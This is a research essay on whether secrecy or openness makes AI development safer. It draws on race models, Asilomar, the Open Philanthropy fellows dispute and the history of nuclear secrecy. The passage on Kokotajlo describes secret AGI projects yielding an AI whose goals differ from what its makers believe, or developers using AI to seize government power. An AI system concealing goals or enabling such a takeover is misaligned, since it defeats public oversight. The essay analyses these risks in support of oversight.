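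The subject of the decision also seems to matter. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, argues that openness does less to win acceptance when a decision trades off human life or well-being against other things. Many people find such trade-offs offensive, so seeing officials make them may not reassure anyone. She warned against generalising from the experiment (reported in IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2014). Still, an AI safety group that publishes its estimate of how many deaths a six-month delay would prevent, and what would be given up in exchange, may lose support by being candid.

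None of these experiments can show that a decision was morally legitimate, because a false explanation might raise acceptance as much as a true one, at least until people find out. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government argued at length that war was necessary, relying partly on classified information. Chinen notes that its two main claims, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and that it had links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States, turned out to be untrue. The results are also little evidence of what happens to trust over years, since participants read a message once and answer questions.

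### Asilomar

In the 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried about creating a microbe that resisted antibiotics or spread cancer genes. The biologists tried to settle the rules for the technique mostly among themselves, and then had to defend the result to the people who lived near their laboratories.

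In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to hold off from experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and from experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. They also called for an international meeting. The moratorium was voluntary, and researchers appear to have kept to it.

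The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers invited about 140 people. Nearly all were scientists, most of whom worked in the field, and a handful were lawyers. Sixteen journalists could attend on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over. Scientists could therefore change their minds during the week without newspapers reporting it the next day, and the public would still get an independent account afterwards.

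The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety. This narrow agenda made agreement possible in less than four days, but the scientists discussed the questions they were best qualified to answer and postponed those on which other people had the most to say. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, objected in an open letter that researchers should not regulate their own work without involving the people it put at risk.

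The participants agreed to end the moratorium and match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and they would postpone the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed guidelines for the research it funded, but private companies did not have to follow them.

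That summer, Harvard University planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some Harvard biologists opposed it, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings at which scientists argued in front of a packed room. The city council asked for a pause and appointed a review board of local residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. They questioned experts on both sides for months, and in early 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The council made the recommendations law in February.

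By Thompson's standard, the biologists did fairly well. They announced the danger and the meeting, gave their reasons and let reporters watch. They did less well on who took part, which explains why Cambridge residents felt entitled to reopen the question. The residents' board reached much the same answer as the experts, after a delay of about seven months. That is some evidence that ordinary people would not simply ban whatever frightened them, though it comes from one unusually well-educated city. AI planners would find the moratorium hard to copy, because no biologist in 1974 stood to lose billions of dollars by waiting.

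### Influence and resistance in AI safety

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that much of what AI safety groups do tends to increase their own power, whatever their motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, favouring job and grant applicants who share their worries, and keeping research private. He called this "structural" power-seeking. He thought AI safety groups did more of it than most advocacy groups because they feel great urgency, judge actions by their consequences and focus on elites.

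Outsiders can't see motives, so they judge a strategy by how it changes the balance of power. Ngo thought this was sensible, because people often invent good arguments for wanting power. Even a well-meant strategy will therefore meet resistance. His examples were criticism of billionaire philanthropy, objections to companies that do not release their models, and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He expected these struggles to get harder as more people, including some who are very good at winning them, realised how valuable control over AI is.

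Ngo recommended more work that informs the public or stops power from becoming too concentrated, since few people would mistake this for a bid for control. He also advised against believing that one's own group must *ensure* that things go well. Someone who believes this will want to control anyone who might spoil the plan, and their resistance will then seem to justify more control. One reader replied that safety advocates should also get better at winning power struggles. This may work for a group that wins quickly, but it would confirm its opponents' suspicion that the group is seeking control.

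A 2023 dispute in Washington showed how private influence on AI policy can raise doubts about legitimacy. In October, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, largely through a fellowship programme run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics quoted in the coverage said the network was shifting attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to speculative catastrophes. They also suspected that it favoured licensing rules that would help the leading developers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

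Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and had led the selection, training and placement of the fellows. Horizon said that it was non-partisan and did not exist to promote a particular view of AI. Congressional offices have long relied on fellows paid by outside organisations, including scientists sponsored by professional societies, because Congress has little technical expertise of its own.

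These replies answer the charge of a hidden conspiracy fairly well. Open Philanthropy published its grants, so the arrangement was at most a shallow secret. But a voter who read a senator's AI proposal would have had no reason to search a foundation's website to find out who paid the person who helped draft it. Naming the fellow and the funder in the proposal would have given voters most of that missing information. Critics who objected to the influence itself would still have wanted to know why one donor could place so many advisers when groups worried about discrimination could not.

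## Does hiding AI capabilities slow a race or speed it up?

Developers who keep quiet about a powerful new model often say that news of it would make their rivals hurry. If they are right, their secrecy protects everyone, including people they never consulted. Several mathematical models of technology races bear on this claim, but they disagree, mostly because they make different assumptions about what competitors can see and how they can respond.

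### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. It can fall anywhere between 0 and *μ* with equal likelihood.
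- *μ* is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Each team chooses its safety level once, and its choice is the best available given the others' choices.

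If two teams have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level *s* and have an equal chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which is 0.75 here, so the risk of disaster is 25%.

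When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or half its capability in this example. Strong teams have room to take precautions, while weak teams know they are probably behind and take more risk. The average risk across all the capabilities the teams might have is 50%.

When every team's capability is public, the leader only has to consider the gap, *Δ*, between itself and the next team. The trailing team can catch up by setting its safety *Δ* below the leader's level, *s*, for a payoff of *s* − *Δ*. Staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worthwhile, or complete safety if the gap is larger than *e*. The average risk is now 52%.

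That average combines large effects in opposite directions. Making capabilities public leads the winner to take more risk when its rival is close behind and less when its rival is far behind. If the two capabilities are 1.0 and 0.8, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.5 when capabilities are private but only 0.2 when they are public. If they are 1.4 and 0.2, it chooses 0.7 when they are private and complete safety when they are public.

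The paper's equations give these risks of disaster when *μ* = 1.5:

| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Ignorance is safest in every row of the table, and Armstrong and colleagues present this as an example of an information hazard. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to this state of ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Frontier developers now test their models constantly, so in practice they can only choose between keeping their results private and publishing them. That choice makes little difference in the table, and whether publishing raises or lowers the risk depends on the enmity between teams. Adding three teams raises the risk much more than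 publishing does.

Secrecy helps more when skill largely determines who wins. With two teams, enmity 1 and *μ* = 4, the risk is about 8% if capabilities are private and 23% if they are public. When capabilities are private, the race is dangerous only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak, whereas when they are public, it is dangerous whenever the teams are close, even if both are very capable.

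### What luck changes

A team in this model always wins if it is ahead by any amount, however small. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two states in a similar race but let luck play a part. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, the chance that state 1 wins is:

exp(*m* *k*₁) / [exp(*m* *k*₁) + exp(*m* *k*₂)]

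The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its lead. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning, and at *m* = 20 the same lead gives it 88%. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

In the paper's main example, with enmity of 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Close rivals cut corners because a small advantage might win them the race. As *m* falls, luck matters more and a small advantage is worth less, so close rivals that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability adjusts more slowly, and if it is weak it may still gamble. A state that learns it is far behind may also stop trying to win.

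Openness does not always add much risk in a decisive race. If the state that is ahead always wins, the risk in this example is about 49% whether capabilities are public or private, according to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as they near the end, when everyone knows which steps remain. Their model therefore supports openness early in a technology's development and more secrecy later. This is hard to apply to AI in late 2026 because nobody has measured how decisive a lead of a few months would be.

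The paper also covers the case where the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, which seems realistic for AI. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

Their historical example of private information making a race worse is the contest to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had discovered that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows how a false belief about a rival can start a build-up, but what happened next doesn't fit the model well. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead.

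Information may do less harm if competitors can make agreements. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a profit-sharing pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Companies promise to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI, which makes losing less painful and so reduces their effective enmity. Suppose enmity is 1, the gap between the top two companies is 0.5, and the winner gives half its profits to causes that the companies value at 60% as much as their own success. Effective enmity falls to 0.625, and the winner's safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Bova and colleagues found that companies would often rationally join a wider range of pledges when all capabilities were public. The benefit depends on the winner keeping its promise, which may be hard to enforce against a company that has just become extremely powerful.

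### When firms can watch and respond

Real developers make many decisions over several years and can change course after seeing what others do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each choose any speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at any moment. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that society can handle without danger, rises at a fixed speed *g* as safety research and institutions improve. If the more capable firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the simplest version, the hazard (the risk per unit of time) is a constant *λ*.

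A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's capability rises. The firms can race at speed 1, or "pace" by both advancing at speed *g* along the threshold, where there is no danger.

Let *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.3, with time in years. A firm that slows from 1 to 0.5 gives up (1 − *g*)*α* = 0.25 in annual profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm avoids (1 − *g*)*β* = 0.15 of harm from the rival's progress. The net cost to each firm is 0.10, so joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when:

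*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.1

A hazard of 0.1 means about a 9.5% chance of disaster in a year. Below that level, both firms would profit more by racing. They count only their own lost profits, so they will accept a risk that the public might find outrageous.

The firms can still fail to pace when the hazard is above 0.1. Suppose the hazard is 0.15 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 a year. Pacing is worth five times a firm's current annual profit, and racing four times. But the danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead. If two level firms are racing and one slows down, the other keeps advancing the frontier, so the slower firm loses ground without making anyone safer. Therefore, both racing and pacing are stable for hazards from 0.1 to 0.25. Above 0.25, a leader on the threshold would gain by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

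Company leaders have described a similar problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### What a delay in detection does

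The September paper also examines hidden capabilities. In this version, a firm's rival sees its new model only when the firm deploys it, after a lag *L*. The model also starts to earn money and create danger at deployment. Each firm keeps pacing as long as everything it has seen suggests the other is pacing too, and races forever once it sees otherwise.

This threat discourages cheating if the rival can carry it out quickly. With a long lag, a cheating firm can race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival cannot close the gap afterwards, because both firms are then moving at full speed.

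With a hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers as before, the paper's formula for the value of cheating simplifies to:

10 − 6e^(−0.1*L*)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the rival notices at once, cheating is worth 4, which is less than the 5 from pacing. It is worth about 4.6 with a lag of one year and 5.1 with a lag of two years. Pacing therefore breaks down once the lag exceeds about 1.8 years. The limit depends heavily on the hazard:

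| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.10 | No lag |
| 0.12 | About 8 months |
| 0.15 | About 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | About 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

These figures come from invented inputs and are not forecasts, but they show that visibility matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Racing remains stable at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

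Developers may be more tempted to cheat in reality than in the model, where a hidden capability brings no benefit until deployment. A real developer can use an unreleased AI system to speed up its own research. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress earlier, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

*Racing to Ruin*, a July paper, models a race between two firms in which a firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival finds out after a random delay. If detection is immediate, neither firm goes beyond a certain level of capability, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because each would fall behind while waiting for the other to notice that it had stopped. The paper also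 shows that better monitoring can sometimes backfire.

The exception is when the firms partly distrust each other. Each thinks its rival may be reckless and never stop, so it is tempted to wait for proof that the rival has stopped before stopping itself. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore discourage both firms from stopping early, although a large enough improvement will encourage them again. A weak inspection scheme might be worse than none in these conditions.

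### Publishing the research itself

Telling rivals how capable a model is differs from telling them how to build it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what happens if every developer immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

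Full publication slows the developers to the same pace as this common rule. No company can get ahead, so none can win customers by being faster. They also all work from the same knowledge, so each bears the full danger that its own research adds.

Bostrom worried about nearly the opposite effect, that shared code would take away the lead a careful developer needs for safety work. Gan, by contrast, assumes that companies mainly want a lead for commercial reasons.

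The 18 months and the 75% in Gan's result come from a scenario, not from data. Part of the contest would return if companies delayed publishing or kept some research to themselves. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read anything that American companies published. Gan's result is a strong argument that private advantage drives the race, but a weak one for publishing the methods behind frontier models now.

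### Why the models disagree

The models differ in what competitors learn and whether they can act on it later.

| Model | What becomes visible | Can competitors respond later? | Effect of more visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capabilities | No | More risk when enmity is high, sometimes less when it is low |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capabilities | No | Less risk than private information, unless small leads decide the race |
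| Fudenberg and Koh, September | A rival's internal progress | Yes, at any time | Pacing is easier to sustain |
| Fudenberg and Koh, July | Whether a rival has stopped | Yes, but stopping is final | Less racing in most cases, but can backfire at intermediate trust |
| Gan | Research findings | No | Slower development if publication is immediate and complete |

If companies choose their precautions only once, they can use information about a rival only to decide whether to gamble on taking fewer precautions. They can't offer to be careful in return for the rival's care, because neither can change its choice later. If they can respond to each other over time, visibility lets each company make its restraint depend on the other's. The same benchmark score may therefore frighten a competitor in one setting and reassure it in another.

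An experiment found signs of both reactions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a multi-round game. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

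The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with the odds nearly doubling in the fuller statistical models. Players who were behind also took more risks. But players were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had played safe.

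The experiment didn't compare games in which players could and couldn't see each other, so it can't show whether secrecy would have helped. Its players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. It does suggest that people respond to a rival's conduct as well as to the size of the danger, and any agreement to pace development relies on that response.

The models in which firms respond to each other repeatedly seem closer to the situation since September 2026, when the heads of the main American developers said they supported a slower pace. Those developers can watch one another and adjust over months. But the models include only two firms, and a government or company with no interest in pacing could still treat every announcement as a reason to hurry.

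### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo once believed that openness would be bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race, which a developer would win by cutting corners on safety or by using its AI aggressively to seize power. In April 2025, he explained in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* why he had changed his mind. He used "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts at every kind of intellectual work.

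He now thought that rivals would race about as hard as they could whether or not they heard of a breakthrough. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what was happening by spying and hacking, even if the American public did not. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. If he is right, secrecy does little to slow competitors and mainly keeps information from people who could supervise the project.

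Kokotajlo predicted that secrecy would leave a few dozen people responsible for checking whether an AGI could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Security worries would discourage this group from consulting outside experts, and its members would want to believe that they had not taken huge risks. He thought the most likely result was an AI that was more capable than people and had different goals from the ones its makers believed it had. He estimated that more openness could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for such problems.

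Even if the AI did what its makers wanted, the makers could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo once thought the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first, but he came to think that they would be tempted too. For example, leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear prosecution and ask their AI how to avoid it. Involving the president would not necessarily help, because the White House could then treat a whistleblower as a traitor instead of investigating the complaint.

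Kokotajlo said he was not confident in this reasoning. He also no longer treated openness as a single scale from total secrecy to published code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He wanted the public to know what the latest systems could do, and scientists to be able to study them, without giving terrorists the weights.

Kokotajlo's argument about oversight doesn't depend on any of the race models. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team knows exactly how safe its AI is and chooses that level. In Kokotajlo's argument, decision-makers may be badly wrong about how safe their AI is, and secrecy makes the error harder to find. A secret project could therefore be more dangerous than an open one even if it were less rushed.

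His claim that rivals are already racing at full speed may be weaker now than when he wrote it. If developers slow down, news of a rival's breakthrough could persuade them to speed up again. But they can't maintain a slowdown for long without some way to see what the others are doing.

### Could announcements speed up domestic rivals?

Even if China's spies learn everything, American companies probably can't spy on one another as effectively as a government can. A domestic competitor could therefore learn something new from an announcement, such as which line of research works, or use the announcement to raise money from investors.

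The start of the space race shows that a public demonstration can speed up a rival. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower gave the delayed American programme higher priority, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months later.

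One reply is that people in the AI industry and their investors usually have a good idea of what competitors are doing, while the public has no equally credible source and can dismiss rumours as marketing. Voters might therefore learn much more from an official announcement than rivals would. AI Futures Project also argues that companies and governments tend to exaggerate the downsides of disclosure, since a published argument that a system is safe does little to help anyone build a stronger one.

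Helping rivals catch up also does much more harm if the leading company would have spent its extra months on safety than if it would have used them to build a still stronger model. A careful company that discloses alone may help reckless competitors and get nothing back. This is a good reason to prefer a rule that applies to all developers over voluntary disclosure by the most cautious one.

A published test score may be enough to make competitors try to match it, but publishing a detailed method also saves them the work of discovering it. Kokotajlo's case for oversight doesn't require a developer to publish its training methods.

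### How far ahead are internal models?

In April 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had a new frontier capability for about three to nine months before announcing it. He gave no data, and outsiders can't easily check the figure because the companies hold the records.

He expected the gap to grow as AI took over more research. Company leaders would have more reasons to stay quiet, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention. They would also need fewer human researchers, so fewer people could leak. Some pressures work against secrecy. A company needs investors and customers, and a data centre the size of a small town is hard to hide, although outsiders who can see the building can't tell what its computers are doing.

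The same delay can also hide a growing difference in ability. If AI doubles the speed of research, a six-month delay will hide roughly what used to be a year of progress.

Kokotajlo's guess predates Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause the general release of new frontier models. Such a pause delays customers' access to a model, but it need not delay when rivals and the public learn what the model can do. A developer could withhold a dangerous model for a year and still publish its test results within a week. For the pacing agreements that Fudenberg and Koh describe, only the delay before rivals can see the progress matters.

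## What did secrecy and candour do in the nuclear case?

Between 1939 and 1953, the people developing the atomic bomb repeatedly had to decide who should know about it. Historians can now read many of the American, German and Soviet records, so they can sometimes check what keeping a secret achieved.

### Szilard tries to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a particle striking an atom made the atom release two more particles, those could strike two more atoms, and so on. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and had the British government keep the patent secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace, finds it unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither. In Grace's *Interview with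 Alex Wellerstein*, the historian Alex Wellerstein defends the officials who took little interest, noting that Szilard's scheme needed a nuclear reaction that nobody had yet observed.

In December 1938, chemists in Germany discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many new neutrons each fission released. If each fission sets off two more, 80 steps will split about a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second. If each sets off fewer than one on average, the reaction dies out.

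Szilard heard about the discovery of fission in New York in January 1939 and feared that Germany would build a bomb. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming that the danger was real.

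On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question, to say that he might later cable a request for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would not print them yet. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr, the Danish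 physicist, went along although he doubted the plan could work.

Joliot refused for several reasons, according to Weart. He believed in the international fellowship of science, and he needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power. He doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement, or that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already published the French result. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community were behind the plan. The French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

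On April 22 the French group published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Germany and Britain soon alerted their governments, and a secret German meeting on fission took place a week later.

This looks like the unilateralist's curse, since one laboratory decided for all the others. But Joliot may have been right that the secret could not last. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that once fission was known, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of one another. German physicists could have done the same, so Joliot's silence might have delayed them only briefly.

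### The withheld papers of 1940

Szilard kept trying to prevent publication. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, not to print his own paper on how to build a reactor. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which fuelled the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

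Szilard had asked a new government committee on uranium to deal with secrecy, but it left the matter to the scientists. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors and proposed that they send papers on fission to a review committee before printing them. Sensitive papers would circulate among a few researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the review committee controlled American publication on fission. As German troops were overrunning France, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

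The censorship had mixed results. German scientists worked out the route to plutonium themselves in July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote his paper. The Soviets learned little from the openly available neptunium paper until their spies drew attention to plutonium three years later. But according to Ord, they realised that the United States must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals.

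Historians disagree most about graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In April 1940 Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got an encouragingly low figure. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists got a much higher figure, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a plant in Norway that the Allies sabotaged. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

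In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reach a different conclusion from the German reports. Physicists measure neutron absorption in millibarns, a unit of area. The larger the area, the more likely an atom is to capture a passing neutron.

| Estimate | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon, predicted by Werner Heisenberg in Germany, 1939 | 3.0 |
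| Pure carbon, measured by Anderson and Fermi, 1940 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon, measured by Walther Bothe in Germany, 1941 | 7.5 (give or take 1) |
| Highest value at which a carbon reactor could work, by a German calculation | 7.8 |
| German graphite, recalculated with modern data | 7.7 |
| Best American graphite of 1942, recalculated with modern data | 4.1 |

Bothe's figure for pure carbon was too high, partly because he missed traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew about the impurity and judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. American manufacturers had an unusually pure petroleum by-product from Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of every kind of coke, the raw material for graphite. Park and colleagues therefore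 see the German choice as a reasonable response to shortages.

If they are right, German scientists would have learned little from Fermi's number that they didn't soon find out. Heisenberg had already predicted the same value. Ord thinks that withholding Fermi's number probably pushed Germany towards heavy water, but he concedes that Soviet scientists published accurate measurements of graphite in a leading journal and that the Germans apparently didn't notice. The secrecy also hurt the Allies, because British scientists had made a similar mistake and dismissed graphite until the Americans corrected them. MIRI reports that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have made much difference, since the project fell far behind for other reasons.

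### Private warnings to governments

Szilard wanted to limit what the public learned, but he also wanted to tell the American government more. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a powerful new bomb might be possible. In response, Roosevelt set up the uranium committee, and popular histories often treat this as the start of the Manhattan Project.

Wellerstein doubts that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt mattered much. Roosevelt's advisers already knew about fission, and the committee formed in response to the letter paid only for modest experiments. He thinks a similar committee would have formed anyway. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years of government involvement and more than 100 times as much in the next three.

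A second private warning had a larger effect. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. An earlier published estimate was many tons. They sent their calculation to the British government in a secret memorandum, arguing that Germany might be working on the same idea and that the best protection was to have a bomb too. Their calculation was possibly the most valuable secret of the period, because the German programme seems never to have considered this kind of bomb.

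The memorandum led to a British study, the MAUD report of July 1941, which concluded that a bomb was practical. Britain sent the report to Washington, where the uranium committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He convinced Lawrence and others. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, then took control of the work and sped it up. In September 1941, a British official, John Cairncross, passed a summary of the report to Moscow. The Soviets therefore learned of its findings at about the same time as the American scientists it was meant for, perhaps slightly earlier.

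The scientists who wrote these warnings feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. But in 1942 the German army decided that the research would not affect the war soon enough and handed it to the education ministry. The Manhattan Project became a top priority that September. Until late in the war, the United States and Britain did surprisingly little to find out how far the Germans had got, so they continued to race a competitor that had largely dropped out. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. Ord still thinks it was reasonable to race, given what the scientists knew and how bad a German monopoly would have been.

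### Hiding the project from Congress

In late 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb would cost about $400 million and that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, points out that secrecy meant to keep the project from Germany thus also kept it from Congress. Bush also worried that legislators would dismiss the bomb as science fiction, and Wellerstein thinks he was probably right. The final cost was about $2 billion, five times the estimate.

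Officials first funded the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 this was no longer enough, so they went to the leaders of Congress, who put $800 million into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson, only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for. When one of them let the secret slip to a journalist, House Speaker Sam Rayburn told the journalist that a good American would not write about it, and no story appeared.

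Other legislators noticed signs of the project. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste, asked about the spending, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to take it on trust. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, kept demanding to see the huge plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until officials let him in. Patterson (1945), a senior official in the War Department, wrote in a memorandum that a House subcommittee had heard about the project in general terms in closed sessions, and that many members of Congress had heard about it from constituents.

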